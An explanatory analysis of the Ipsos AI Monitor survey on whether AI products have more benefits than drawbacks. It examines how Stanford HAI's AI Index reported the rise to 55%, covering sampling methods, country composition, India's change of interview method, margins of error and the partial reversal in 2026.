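# The Ipsos finding that global optimism about AI rose to 55% by 2024

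## What Ipsos asked, whom it asked, and what the AI Index reported

The AI Index is a yearly report on artificial intelligence (AI) from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The first highlight of the 2025 edition's chapter on public opinion is that the world "grows cautiously optimistic" about AI products and services. The chapter reports that the share of people who think these have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024. Emily Capstick (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, took both numbers from Ipsos, a market research and polling company. She left out Ipsos's methodology for brevity and referred readers to the survey itself.

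Ipsos now publishes this survey as the Ipsos AI Monitor. The 2022 and 2023 rounds first came out under other titles, but Ipsos (2024) counts them as part of the same series. Each round, or wave, goes by its year of publication, although people gave the "2022" answers in November and December 2021.

### The question

Respondents react to a list of statements about AI. The headline figure comes from the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) prints the full wording used in the 2022 wave. Respondents in that wave first read a definition of AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence", then said how much they agreed or disagreed with each statement. That definition is broad enough to include a satnav or a film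 recommendation as well as a factory robot.

It is unclear whether later respondents read the same definition. In the 2024 report, Ipsos prints only the question (how much people agree or disagree) and the statement. Ipsos may still have shown respondents the definition, since a chart label can shorten the full question. If Ipsos dropped it, people in 2024 answered based on their own idea of AI, which by then may well have been a chatbot.

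For the benefits question, Ipsos asked how much people agree but publishes a single figure for agreement, so a person who agrees somewhat counts the same as one who agrees very much. For another question in the 2024 wave, on whether AI will change people's jobs, Ipsos does separate "very likely" from "somewhat likely".

### Three waves

Ipsos ran the first wave of the survey for the World Economic Forum, according to its press release *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022). *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) is the press release for the second wave.

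| Wave | Interviews | Countries | People | Average agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19 November to 3 December 2021 | 28 | 19,504 | 52% |
| 2023 | 26 May to 9 June 2023 | 31 | 22,816 | 54% |
| 2024 | 19 April to 3 May 2024 | 32 | 23,685 | 55% |

The first wave therefore took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the other two took place after it. Capstick presents the comparison of 2022 with 2024 as showing how sentiment shifted since ChatGPT's launch. That is roughly fair, but the two sets of interviews were nearly two and a half years apart, and ChatGPT had not been released during the first of those years. The list of countries also changed between waves, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes.

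### How Ipsos arrives at a national figure

Ipsos draws its respondents from people who take surveys on its online platform, Global Advisor. In 2024 it interviewed about 1,000 people in each of twelve countries: Great Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Japan, mainland China, Australia and New Zealand. It interviewed about 500 in each of nineteen others, including Belgium, Mexico, the Netherlands and South Korea.

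India's sample differed from those of the other countries. In 2024 it had about 2,200 people, and interviewers spoke to about 1,800 of them face to face, although the charts describe everyone in the survey as "online adults". The 2023 sample had the same make-up, but the 2022 sample had only about 500 people, all online. Agreement in India fell from 71% in 2022 to 65% in 2023, and the published figures do not show how much of that drop came from a change of opinion and how much from the changes in sample and interview method.

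In most countries, Ipsos surveys people aged 16 to 74. The minimum age is 18 in Canada, India, Ireland, Malaysia, South Africa, Türkiye and the United States, 20 in Thailand, and 21 in Indonesia and Singapore. Outside India, the survey excludes people aged 75 or over. This probably raises the result slightly, since agreement falls with age. In the 2022 wave, 57% of people under 35 agreed, compared with 46% of those aged 50 to 74.

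Ipsos then weights the answers so that each sample matches the country's latest census. If older women are underrepresented in the sample, each older woman's answer counts for more than one, and answers from overrepresented groups count for less than one. The national figure is the weighted share of respondents who agree.

Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes. It does not remove differences in opinion between people who join an online panel and people of the same age and sex who would never join one, and in some countries those differences are large. Ipsos describes its 2024 samples in 13 countries as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population: Mexico, Brazil, Colombia, Peru, Chile, China, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore, Malaysia, Ireland, Türkiye and South Africa. It advises readers to treat these results as the views of the more "connected" part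 of society. India's sample covers a large part of its urban population and excludes the countryside. In these 14 of the 32 countries, the percentage does not describe the whole adult public.

Most of these fourteen countries are near the top of the ranking. Of the thirteen countries with the highest agreement in 2024, only South Korea had a sample that Ipsos considers representative of the general population under 75. The bias very likely pushes the figures up. Across the 28 countries of the 2022 wave, 59% of highly educated people agreed with the benefits statement, compared with 45% of those with little education; the shares were 57% for high-income households and 50% for low-income ones. A sample with too many graduates will therefore tend to overstate a country's enthusiasm for AI, though the published results don't show by how much. South Korea's 66% shows that a high figure doesn't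 require such a sample, and the 47-point gap between China (83%) and the Netherlands (36%) is more than three times the 14-point education gap.

### The credibility interval

To calculate the margin of error that usually accompanies a newspaper poll, a pollster has to know each person's chance of being sampled, as in a random draw from a list of all addresses. Pollsters don't know this chance for online panels, because people decide for themselves whether to join. Ipsos also pointed out in a paper that internet use is uneven across the population, so the chance of reaching any given person online is hard to establish.

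Ipsos instead gives a credibility interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with an assumption about the plausible values of a quantity and combines it with the data to get a range that probably contains the true value. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US pollsters, thought the practice was new enough to need a public explanation, so it issued *Understanding a credibility interval*.

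Ipsos gives an interval of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a poll of 1,000 people and plus or minus 5.0 for a poll of 500 (for the latter, the full report on the 2022 wave gives 4.8 and its press release 5.0). A move from 37% to 47% is ten percentage points. Ipsos's intervals are slightly wider than the textbook margins of error for purely random samples of those sizes, which are about 3.1 and 4.4 points at the usual 95% level with opinion evenly split.

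Germany's true figure for 2024, reported as 47%, could therefore be anywhere from about 43.5% to 50.5%. The Dutch figure of 36% comes from only 500 people and could be anywhere from 31% to 41%. That range also contains the results for Belgium, the United States and Canada, so the order of the countries at the bottom of the table means little.

A change between two waves is less certain than either figure alone, because both samples can be off. The usual rule for independent samples is to square the two intervals, add them and take the square root. This gives an uncertainty on the change of about 5 points where Ipsos interviewed 1,000 people each time and about 7 where it interviewed 500. This rough calculation treats the intervals as if they were ordinary margins of error.

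AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) warns that a credibility interval rests on assumptions that may be hard to check, that the results may be sensitive to those assumptions, and that the underlying error in opt-in online polls "remains a concern". The plus-or-minus figure covers random variation in sampling within a panel, but gives little indication of whether the panel resembles the country. In *Our Brave New World*, its reply to AAPOR's original statement, Ipsos called the statement fair and balanced, defended the Bayesian approach as one possible way to handle such samples, and conceded that it did not have all the answers.

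### What the AI Index reported

In the body of the chapter, Capstick calls the rise from 52% to 55% "modest", which is more restrained than the wording in the highlights. The figure is an average of national percentages, and Ipsos notes that it is not adjusted for population or intended as a total, but Capstick describes it as a proportion of "the global population". In its introduction to the 2024 wave, Ipsos found "very little change" since 2023 and wondered whether attitudes had reached a peak or merely a plateau.

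Capstick also counts the countries where the share agreeing rose between 2022 and 2024, which were 18 of the 26 surveyed in both waves. In Ipsos's rounded percentages, the share was unchanged in Peru and Belgium and fell in Brazil, Chile, India, Malaysia, Poland and Spain. This count ignores the size of each change. Argentina's rise from 55% to 57%, with 500 people in each wave, is well within the range of chance, but it counts as much as the ten-point rise in Germany or France, two of the five formerly sceptical countries whose rises Capstick lists.

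She names China (83%), Indonesia (80%) and Thailand (77%) at the top of the 2024 ranking. She gives Canada (40%), the United States (39%) and the Netherlands (36%) as examples of countries where only a minority agree. Belgium (38%) falls between the United States and the Netherlands but isn't mentioned in the highlights.

Ipsos published the full breakdown of answers for 2024, and many people had no opinion. "Only a minority" therefore does not mean that everyone else took the opposite view.

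| 2024 wave | Agree | Don't know | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-country average | 55% | 16% | 29% |
| China | 83% | 6% | 10% |
| Indonesia | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| Thailand | 77% | 8% | 16% |
| Canada | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| United States | 39% | 21% | 41% |
| Belgium | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 22% | 42% |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100.)

No country had a majority who disagreed. The Netherlands had the highest share, at 42%, and it and the United States were the only countries where more people disagreed than agreed. The US gap was two points, well inside the credibility interval, so US opinion in that wave is best described as evenly split, with a fifth of people undecided. Switzerland was about as evenly divided, with 42% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. Belgium had one of the lowest "agree" shares, but it also had the largest undecided share of any country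 in the survey, at more than a quarter, and Belgians who had a view leaned slightly towards the benefits. The undecided shares in Poland (26%) and Japan (25%) were almost as large.

A majority agreed in 17 of the 32 countries, and exactly half agreed in Spain. Excluding the undecided, average agreement was about 65%, calculated from Ipsos's rounded figures.

The three-point increase in agreement could have come from people who used to disagree, or from people who had no opinion in 2021 and had formed a favourable one by 2024. Ipsos's report on the 2022 wave gives only the share who agreed, so readers cannot distinguish the two from the published comparison.

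## How the 55% average is calculated and how much of the rise remains

The three-point rise is a difference between two averages, and each average covers a different list of countries. To get the 55% for 2024, Ipsos adds up the national percentages and divides by the number of countries. The 32 published figures sum to 1,762, and dividing by 32 gives 55.06. The 28 figures for 2022 sum to 1,459, which gives 52.11. (These and all later calculations use Ipsos's rounded percentages.)

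The average gives every country the same weight, regardless of its population or how many people were interviewed there. A ten-point change in either New Zealand, with about 5 million people, or China, with about 1.4 billion, moves the 2024 average by 0.3 points. If all 23,685 respondents were pooled into one sample, agreement would be about 54%.

The 55% figure describes the average surveyed country, and most countries weren't surveyed. South Africa is the only African country in the 2024 wave, so Nigeria, Egypt and Ethiopia have no influence on the result. Ipsos warns that the average is "not intended to suggest a total result", yet Capstick (2025), in *Public Opinion*, calls it "the share of individuals" globally, which suggests that 55 of every 100 people in the world agree.

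To match the AI Index's wording more closely, a survey would need to cover many more countries. The polling company Gallup is now asking about AI in more than 140 countries through its 2026 World Poll. Lau and Nugroho write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data on how people think about AI exist yet.

### The same 26 countries in 2022 and 2024

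Because every country counts equally, the average can change when the list of countries changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Russia and Saudi Arabia left the survey after 2022. In 2022, 53% of respondents in Russia had agreed with the benefits statement, as had 76% in Saudi Arabia, the second-highest share that year. By 2024 Ipsos had added Indonesia (80%), Thailand (77%), Singapore (66%), New Zealand (48%), Ireland (45%) and Switzerland (42%). The six newcomers average about 60%, so they raised the 2024 figure.

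Leaving out all eight countries gives a fair comparison:

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries surveyed in that wave | 52.1% (28 countries) | 55.1% (32 countries) | +3.0 |
| The 26 countries surveyed in both | 51.2% | 54.0% | +2.8 |

Almost all of the rise remains when only the countries surveyed in both years are compared, partly because two distortions happen to nearly cancel out. Removing Russia and Saudi Arabia, which were not in the 2024 survey, lowers the 2022 average by about 0.9 points, and removing the six countries added by 2024 lowers the 2024 average by about 1.1 points. If Ipsos had lost the two countries without adding any, its published figures would have been 52% and 54%, and the AI Index would have reported a rise of two points.

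Chance probably doesn't explain the remaining 2.8-point rise. For one country, the uncertainty on a change between two waves is roughly 5 to 7 points, but random errors in different countries partly cancel when they are averaged. Even if the uncertainty were 7 points in all 26 countries, it would be only about 1.4 points for the average change (7 divided by the square root of 26). The average rise is therefore more certain than the rise in most individual countries. This reasoning covers only errors that differ randomly from country to country. If Ipsos changed something everywhere at once, such as the introduction to the question, averaging across more countries would not reduce the error.

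### India's changing sample

India, one of the 26 countries, had the largest fall in the comparison, from 71% to 62%. Ipsos also changed its method most in India, moving from online interviews in 2022 to mostly face-to-face ones from 2023 to 2025.

Ipsos went back to online interviews in India in 2026, and agreement rose to nearly 80%, from 67% a year earlier, according to *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026). Ipsos prints no trend for India beside the 2026 result, probably because the sample changed. The 2024 sample covered social classes A, B and C in cities and larger towns. The 1,000 people interviewed in 2026 were all from class A, the top group in a classification that Indian market researchers use. Ipsos (2026) describes them as "affluent online consumers". Suresh Ramalingam, the head of Ipsos India, also cautioned that the results reflect a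 higher social class and a more urban view.

Answers to two other statements help to separate a change of opinion from a change in who was asked:

| India, % agreeing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Online | Mostly face to face | Mostly face to face | Mostly face to face | Online, class A only |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 71% | 65% | 62% | 67% | Nearly 80% |
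| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 72% | 64% | 64% | 67% | 82% |
| I know which products and services use AI | 69% | 62% | 62% | 65% | 81% |

Between the first two waves, the share of Indians who said they understood AI fell by eight points, while the average across all countries rose by three. The fall probably occurred because interviewers reached people whom the online panel had missed and who knew less about AI. Indians are unlikely to have become less familiar with AI during those 18 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. All three results then rose by 13 to 16 points when Ipsos returned to an online sample.

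Some of the 2026 jump may be real, since AI use was growing. But among the Indian figures, only those for 2023 to 2025 were collected in roughly the same way, and they show little lasting change (65%, 62% and 67%). The fall from 71% to 62% and the later rise to 80% are therefore poor evidence that Indians' views of AI worsened and then improved.

This problem has little effect on the country average. India is one of 26 countries, so its nine-point fall lowers the average by about 0.3 points. Without India, the same-country rise would be 3.3 points rather than 2.8.

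India's change of method would be a large problem in an average weighted by population. China and India have about 1.4 billion people each, against roughly 1.7 billion in the other 24 countries together, so they would have more than 60% of the weight. Agreement rose by five points in China and fell by nine in India, and the net fall across the two would roughly cancel the rise in the other 24 countries. Without India, the weighted rise is about four points. These are rough calculations with round population figures, but they show that a population-weighted trend would depend mostly on how India's change of method is handled.

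Weighting all 32 countries in the 2024 wave by population would raise the level of agreement to about 66%, from the published 55%. This wouldn't be an improvement on the plain average, because about 1,000 better-connected Chinese respondents would represent 1.4 billion people.

### When the rise happened

Ipsos's published averages rose across the first four waves, from 52% to 54%, 55% and 56%, but the trend is different when the list of countries is held fixed. Twenty-four countries took part in all five waves from 2022 to 2026, not counting India, whose samples are not comparable. China is not among them because Ipsos did not publish results for it in 2023 or 2025.

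| Wave | Interviews | Average of the same 24 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | November to December 2021 | 49.2% |
| 2023 | May to June 2023 | 52.4% |
| 2024 | April to May 2024 | 52.5% |
| 2025 | March to April 2025 | 53.5% |
| 2026 | March to April 2026 | 52.0% |

Almost all of the increase came between the first two waves. Agreement rose by 3.2 points in those 18 months, with gains in 18 of the 24 countries. It then barely moved for a year, as gains in 12 countries offset losses in eight. The one-point gain in 2025 is small enough to be chance. The 1.5-point fall in 2026 is about as large as chance alone would be likely to produce, so it may or may not be the start of a decline. Agreement in these countries was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2023.

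The AI Index's comparison of 2022 with 2024 therefore gives the correct size of the change but doesn't show that the rise had mostly ended by the middle of 2023. A reader could easily assume it was still under way in 2024.

Ipsos's own commentary fits this pattern. In 2024, the company was already asking whether attitudes had reached a peak or a plateau. Ipsos (2025) described nervousness about AI as mostly flat over the previous year but still well above its 2022 level, and noted that the 2022 interviews came before ChatGPT's public launch.

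ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the first two waves, may have caused the rise. The share of people who expected AI to profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years also rose between those waves, from 60% to 66%, then stayed at 66% in 2024. Something seems to have changed how people thought about AI in that period.

But there are only two measurements, taken 18 months apart. Agreement may already have been rising before ChatGPT came out, and we can't check without an earlier wave. Much else happened in those months, including the release of popular image generators and the easing of the pandemic. We also can't estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT by looking at similar countries, because there is no group of them that ChatGPT and the news about it didn't reach.

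A change in the questionnaire could also produce a single rise followed by a plateau. If Ipsos dropped its definition of AI after the 2022 wave, people may have pictured robots in 2021 and a chatbot in 2023, so agreement could rise without anyone changing their view of either. The share who said that AI had already profoundly changed their lives was 49% in both waves, which is some evidence that the new format didn't simply make people more likely to agree with everything. ChatGPT is still a plausible cause of the rise, perhaps the most plausible, but the survey can't establish that it was the cause.

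### Two figures for 2025

The next edition of the AI Index reported a much faster rise. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks went from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Ipsos's own report on the 2025 wave gives a 30-country average of 56%.

Part of the difference comes from China, which is missing from Ipsos's 2025 report. Stanford HAI explains in a footnote that Ipsos supplied Chinese data for that year. The AI Index lists a nine-point rise for China since 2022, which puts its 2025 figure at about 87%. Adding China to the 30 published results raises the average only from 56% to 57%.

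China can't account for the rest of the gap. Even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, the average of the 31 countries would be just over 57%, still short of 59%. A different method of averaging doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Pooling all respondents, assuming 1,000 in China, gives about 56%, and weighting by population would give a figure far above 59%.

Most of the other 2025 figures in the same AI Index chart are what one would expect after adding China. For example, excitement about AI products is 53% instead of Ipsos's 52%, and nervousness is 52% instead of 53%. The only figure besides the 59% that stands out is the share of people who trust other people not to discriminate, which is 55% in the chart and 45% in Ipsos's results. Adding a single country could not raise that average above 47%.

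The two figures in the chart that don't fit look like copying mistakes, though Stanford HAI has not said they are. The web version of its *Public Opinion* (2026) still gives 59% and has no correction note, although it does differ from the PDF elsewhere. For example, the share of US work hours that experts expect AI to assist with by 2030 is 80% in the PDF's highlights and 18% on the web page. Another possible explanation is that Ipsos sent Stanford HAI unpublished revised data for other countries. Without such data, 59% can't be reproduced, and the best estimate for 2025 is 56% without China or about 57% with it.

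On that estimate, the average for the 31 countries with data in both years, including China, rose from 55.3% in 2024 to about 57.0% in 2025. That gain of 1.7 points is less than half the four points the AI Index reported. About 40% of the gain came from India, Indonesia, Singapore and China, none of which is among the 24 countries in the five-wave comparison.

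## The gains in sceptical countries and their partial loss by 2026

More than half of the rise between 2022 and 2024 came from five countries: Germany, France, Great Britain, Canada and the United States. Across the 26 countries surveyed in both years, the national changes add up to a net gain of 74 points, 40 of them from these five. In one of the highlights of the 2025 AI Index, Capstick writes that optimism grew most sharply in the countries that had been the most sceptical, and lists these five as examples.

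She writes the gains with a percent sign (Germany's is "10%"), but they are percentage points. Agreement in Germany rose from 37% to 47%, a relative increase of about 27%. A 10% increase would have brought it to only about 41%. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI gives such changes in percentage points.

The choice of examples also makes the pattern look stronger than it was. Eight of the 26 countries had agreement below 40% in 2022. The highlight leaves out three of them: Australia, which gained seven points, the Netherlands, which gained three, and Belgium, which gained none. The five listed countries gained 8.0 points on average, and all eight gained about 6.3. The claim still holds for the sceptical countries as a group, because the other 18 countries gained only 1.3 points on average, or 1.9 without India, whose sample changed.

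### Which changes are larger than chance

The margin on a change between waves with samples of about 1,000 people each is √(3.5² + 3.5²), which is 3.5 × √2, or about 4.9 points. For samples of 500 each, it is 5.0 × √2, or about 7.1 points.

In late 2021, Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in each of the five countries and in Australia, Japan and China, and about 500 in each of Türkiye, the Netherlands and Belgium. The sample sizes in these countries were the same in 2024.

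| Country | People per wave | 2022 | 2024 | Change in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,000 | 37% | 47% | +10 | 4.9 |
| France | 1,000 | 31% | 41% | +10 | 4.9 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 38% | 46% | +8 | 4.9 |
| Canada | 1,000 | 32% | 40% | +8 | 4.9 |
| Australia | 1,000 | 37% | 44% | +7 | 4.9 |
| Japan | 1,000 | 42% | 48% | +6 | 4.9 |
| China | 1,000 | 78% | 83% | +5 | 4.9 |
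| United States | 1,000 | 35% | 39% | +4 | 4.9 |
| Türkiye | 500 | 60% | 69% | +9 | 7.1 |
| Netherlands | 500 | 33% | 36% | +3 | 7.1 |
| Belgium | 500 | 38% | 38% | 0 | 7.1 |

The changes in Germany, France, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and Türkiye exceed the margin of error. China's barely does, and even that is uncertain because a published rise of five points could, before rounding, be anything from just over four to just under six. The US rise is too small to distinguish from chance. Among the 15 countries not in the table, only India's result changed by more than its margin of error.

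With 26 countries, one or two changes would probably exceed the margin of error by chance alone. Eight rises exceeded it, so most of them are very likely real.

Two samples of 1,000 are too small to detect a four-point change reliably, so the US result doesn't show that American opinion stayed the same. US agreement rose from 35% to 37%, 39% and then 42% in 2025, and the seven-point rise over those four waves exceeds the margin of error. Capstick was probably right that Americans had become more favourable, but the 2022 and 2024 figures were weak evidence for it.

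### The Netherlands as a warning

Dutch agreement over the five waves was 33%, 43%, 36%, 43% and 38%. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which had only the first two figures to compare, listed six Western countries where opinion had improved and described the Netherlands as "experiencing the most significant shift". Stanford HAI repeated this in its online list of the chapter's main findings. A year later, Dutch agreement was the lowest of all 32 countries.

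The Netherlands' ten-point rise to 43% was larger than the 7.1-point margin, so it would count as real under the test above. But Stanford HAI singled out the country because its rise was the largest of the six. Chance is likely to have exaggerated the largest change in a group, especially if the sample is small. A margin calculated for one country chosen in advance is therefore too small for a country chosen because it moved the most.

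Dutch opinion may hardly have changed, but a real rise of a few points after 2022, plus noise, fits the data better. A constant 38% lies within the credibility interval in every wave, but at the very edge in three of the five. Ipsos (2026) doubled the Dutch sample to about 1,000 people for the latest wave, so its figure of 38% is the most precise in the series.

Germany's results, by contrast, rose in every wave up to 2025, from 37% to 42%, 47% and 49%. Australia's rose from 37% to 40%, 44% and 47%. Sampling error alone would rarely produce such a steady rise over four waves.

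### Did the lowest countries rise only because they were lowest?

The most sceptical countries could show the largest gains without any special change of opinion, through what statisticians call regression to the mean. Every survey result reflects both real opinion and sampling error. A country near the bottom of the 2022 ranking is more likely than others to have had a sample with too few people who like AI. The error in the next sample is unrelated, so the country's result will tend to rise even if nobody there changes their mind. Results for countries near the top will tend to fall for the same reason.

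Across the 26 countries, a country that started 10 points lower in 2022 gained, on average, about 1.6 points more by 2024. The correlation between the 2022 level and the change by 2024 is about −0.47. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the gain fell in a perfectly straight line as the starting level rose, and 0 that the two had no linear relationship.)

India accounts for part of this, because it started high and its result fell after the change of interview method. Without India, the correlation is −0.39 and the extra gain is about 1.2 points. With only 25 countries, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in twenty, so the pattern itself isn't certain.

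Regression to the mean explains only a small part of the larger gains in countries that started out more sceptical. The size of the effect depends on how much of the variance between countries in 2022 was error. The national results had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of about 14 points, and Ipsos's credibility intervals imply a typical sampling error of a little over 2 points. Squaring these figures gives variances of about 190 and 5, so error made up just under 3% of the variance. From this effect alone, a country that started 10 points lower would gain about 0.3 points more, compared with the observed 1.6.

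The five countries Capstick highlighted started about 17 points below the 26-country average. Regression to the mean would account for only about half a point of their eight-point gain.

This calculation covers only random sampling error, and results may vary between waves for other reasons, such as which panel members are active that month. Brazil's results were 57%, 64%, 56% and 58% in the first four waves, which hints at some extra variation, since Ipsos usually interviews about 1,000 people there. If every country has some extra variation, regression to the mean accounts for more than 0.3 points of the pattern, though it would have to be several times larger to explain all of it.

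A low start didn't guarantee a gain. Belgium and Britain both began at 38%, but by 2024 Britain had reached 46% while Belgium hadn't moved. Türkiye began well above the average, at 60%, and rose by nine points, more than Britain or Canada. Agreement also rose in China, where it was already the highest of any country surveyed in 2022.

### The reversal in 2026

The gains in the five countries lasted until 2025. In its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reported increases since 2022 of 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. Ipsos then published its 2026 results, which showed that agreement had fallen in all five.

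| Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 37% | 42% | 47% | 49% | 37% | 0 |
| France | 31% | 37% | 41% | 41% | 38% | +7 |
| Great Britain | 38% | 46% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 0 |
| Canada | 32% | 38% | 40% | 40% | 34% | +2 |
| United States | 35% | 37% | 39% | 42% | 38% | +3 |
| Mean of the five | 34.6% | 40.0% | 42.6% | 43.0% | 37.0% | +2.4 |

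The mean fell by six points in one year. Averaging five countries reduces the margin of error on a change to about 2.2 points (4.9 divided by √5), so chance probably doesn't explain the overall fall. Germany's 12-point drop is more than twice the 4.9-point margin for a single country, and Canada's six-point drop also exceeds that margin. Britain's five-point drop is borderline, and the drops of four points in the US and three in France could be due to chance.

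Germany and Britain are back at their 2022 levels. Canada and the US are slightly higher, but by less than the margin of error. France has kept seven of the ten points it gained and is the only one of the five where agreement is still clearly above its 2022 level. The AI Index's claim about sceptical countries fairly described the data up to 2024, but most of the change did not last.

The same five rich, sceptical countries account for most of the small drop in the 24-country average in 2026. Across the 24 countries in the five-wave comparison, the national changes between 2025 and 2026 add up to a net fall of about 35 points, and 30 of those came from these five. The other 19 fell by about 0.3 points on average, which is practically no change.

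More countries leaned against AI products in 2026. More people disagreed than agreed in six countries that year, compared with two in 2024 and none in 2025, when Canada was tied at 40% each.

The apparent trend depends on the starting year. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) compares Britain's 38% with the 46% of 2023 and describes a fall, but the figure is unchanged from the 38% of 2022. The British figures look most like a temporary rise that followed ChatGPT's release and lasted two or three years.

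### Is Germany's drop real?

A fall of 12 points in one year is unusual enough to suggest that one of the samples may have been unrepresentative. No obvious change of method explains it. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 Germans aged 16 to 74 online in both years, from 21 March to 4 April in 2025 and from 20 March to 3 April in 2026.

According to Ipsos, the share of Germans who are excited about AI products also fell, from 45% to 37%. This is limited support for the fall in optimism. The same people answered both questions, so an unrepresentative sample would distort both.

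A separate poll, commissioned by the German digital industry association Bitkom, is better evidence. Of the 1,003 people surveyed, all aged 16 and over, 69% see AI more as an opportunity, down from 74% a year earlier, and 27% see it more as a danger, up from 23%. The fall in the share who see an opportunity is less than half as large as the fall Ipsos found, and is close to what chance could produce. The two falls needn't match, because Bitkom asks about AI in general and Ipsos asks about products and services that use it. Germans probably did become less favourable between 2025 and 2026, perhaps by less than 12 points.

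### Possible reasons

Ipsos doesn't ask people why they agree or disagree, so its explanations are conjectures. Ipsos researchers in Britain suggest that people there may have lost enthusiasm because they see AI as "not living up to the hype".

Some of the survey's other answers fit this idea. In the 2022 wave, 46% of Britons and 44% of Germans expected AI products to profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years. More than four years later, only 35% of Britons and 33% of Germans said that this had happened in the past three to five years. In both countries that is two points more than said so in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. German workers were the least likely in any of the 32 countries to say that AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year (38%, against an average of 62%). In Britain, 45% of workers said so.

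Excitement also fell by eight points in both Britain and Germany between 2025 and 2026, but nervousness rose only from 61% to 62% in Britain and fell from 46% to 41% in Germany. If growing fear of AI had caused the drop in excitement, more people would probably have said that AI makes them nervous. Germans in particular seem to have become less interested in AI products rather than more alarmed by them.

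The explanation has problems, though. People who expected AI to change their lives did not necessarily want it to, so some of them may be relieved rather than disappointed. The share of Germans who think AI will reduce the time they need to get things done also rose by four points to 44%, so not all of Germans' expectations of AI have collapsed. And if AI has been falling short for years, it is hard to see why opinion in Germany would improve until 2025 and then drop suddenly.

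Worry about jobs is another possible explanation. The share of Germans who expect AI to improve the job market fell from 21% to 14% in a year. In Britain the share is also 14%, and 56% expect AI to make the job market worse. Someone who finds AI useful could still decide that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits because it may hurt employment. This explanation might even be stronger if AI works well than if it disappoints.

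Two of Ipsos's German researchers commented on the results, but neither directly explained the fall. In a release aimed at advertisers (Ipsos, 2026), chief analytics officer Markus Eberl warns that companies can quickly lose credibility if they don't label AI-generated content or have people check it. Only 16% of Germans are comfortable with AI making political advertisements with realistic generated video, down eight points in a year, and comfort with AI-targeted advertising fell five points to 36%. Distrust of AI content may have spread to AI products in general, but it is just as possible that Germans cooled on AI for some other reason and became warier of these uses as a result.

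Robert Grimm, who directs political and social research at Ipsos in Germany, thinks countries differ partly because people's attitudes to AI depend on how they see their country's future. This would also explain the German drop only if Germans had become much more pessimistic about their country's future between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

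## What the answers do and do not show about optimism

Ipsos also asked the same people whether AI products and services make them nervous, and those answers changed much more. The average share who said yes rose from 39% in 2022 to 50% in 2024. In the 26 countries surveyed in both years, it rose by 9.8 points, compared with 2.8 for agreement on the benefits question. It rose in 24 of those countries, including France (from 32% to 49%), Britain (from 50% to 64%) and Sweden (from 37% to 56%). It stayed the same in Spain and fell by two points in India, where Ipsos had changed its sample.

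Agreement on the benefits question rose mostly before mid-2023. Ipsos found that nervousness rose by 12 points over the same 18 months, then fell by two in 2024. Nervousness did not grow mainly in countries where agreement about AI's benefits was falling. Without India, the correlation between countries' changes on the two questions is only 0.14, and France had one of the largest increases on both.

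These answers are compatible. For the benefits question, people compare good effects with bad ones. For the other, they report a feeling, and people can be nervous about something they consider worthwhile, such as an operation. In Thailand, 77% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 52% were nervous, which adds up to 129%, so at least 29% of Thai respondents gave both answers. The same calculation gives at least 10% in Britain. In the Netherlands the two shares add up to only 85%, so it is possible that no one there gave both.

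Between 2023 and 2024, agreement about AI's benefits rose to 55%, but the share of people who trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data fell from 50% to 47%. Stanford HAI reported both changes. In the 30 countries with results for both years, trust fell by about 2.4 points. Excitement about AI products went from 54% to 53%.

So the same interviews could support a headline about growing anxiety, like the one Ipsos gave its 2023 release, *AI is making the world more nervous*.

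### Products and services are not society

Capstick calls the rise in agreement modest. In the foreword to the same report, the AI Index's co-directors, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, describe "a notable rise in optimism about AI's potential to deliver broad societal benefits". Three points is a small rise to call notable. More importantly, Ipsos asked about products and services, not societal benefits. A respondent may have answered based on whether a translation app or a chatbot is useful.

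Ipsos has separate questions that come closer to societal benefits. It asks whether the increased use of AI will make particular things better, make them worse or leave them the same over the next three to five years. These were the averages in 2024:

| | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| The time it takes me to get things done | 55% | 10% |
| My entertainment options | 51% | 13% |
| My health | 38% | 13% |
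| My job (asked only of people with a job) | 37% | 16% |
| The economy in my country | 36% | 21% |
| The job market | 31% | 36% |
| The amount of disinformation on the internet | 30% | 37% |

People were most hopeful about saving time and being entertained. They were more hopeful about their own job than about the job market, and more of them expected AI to harm the job market than to help it. These expectations barely changed between 2023 and 2024. The share expecting AI to improve the job market went from 32% to 31%, and the share expecting it to improve the economy went from 34% to 36%.

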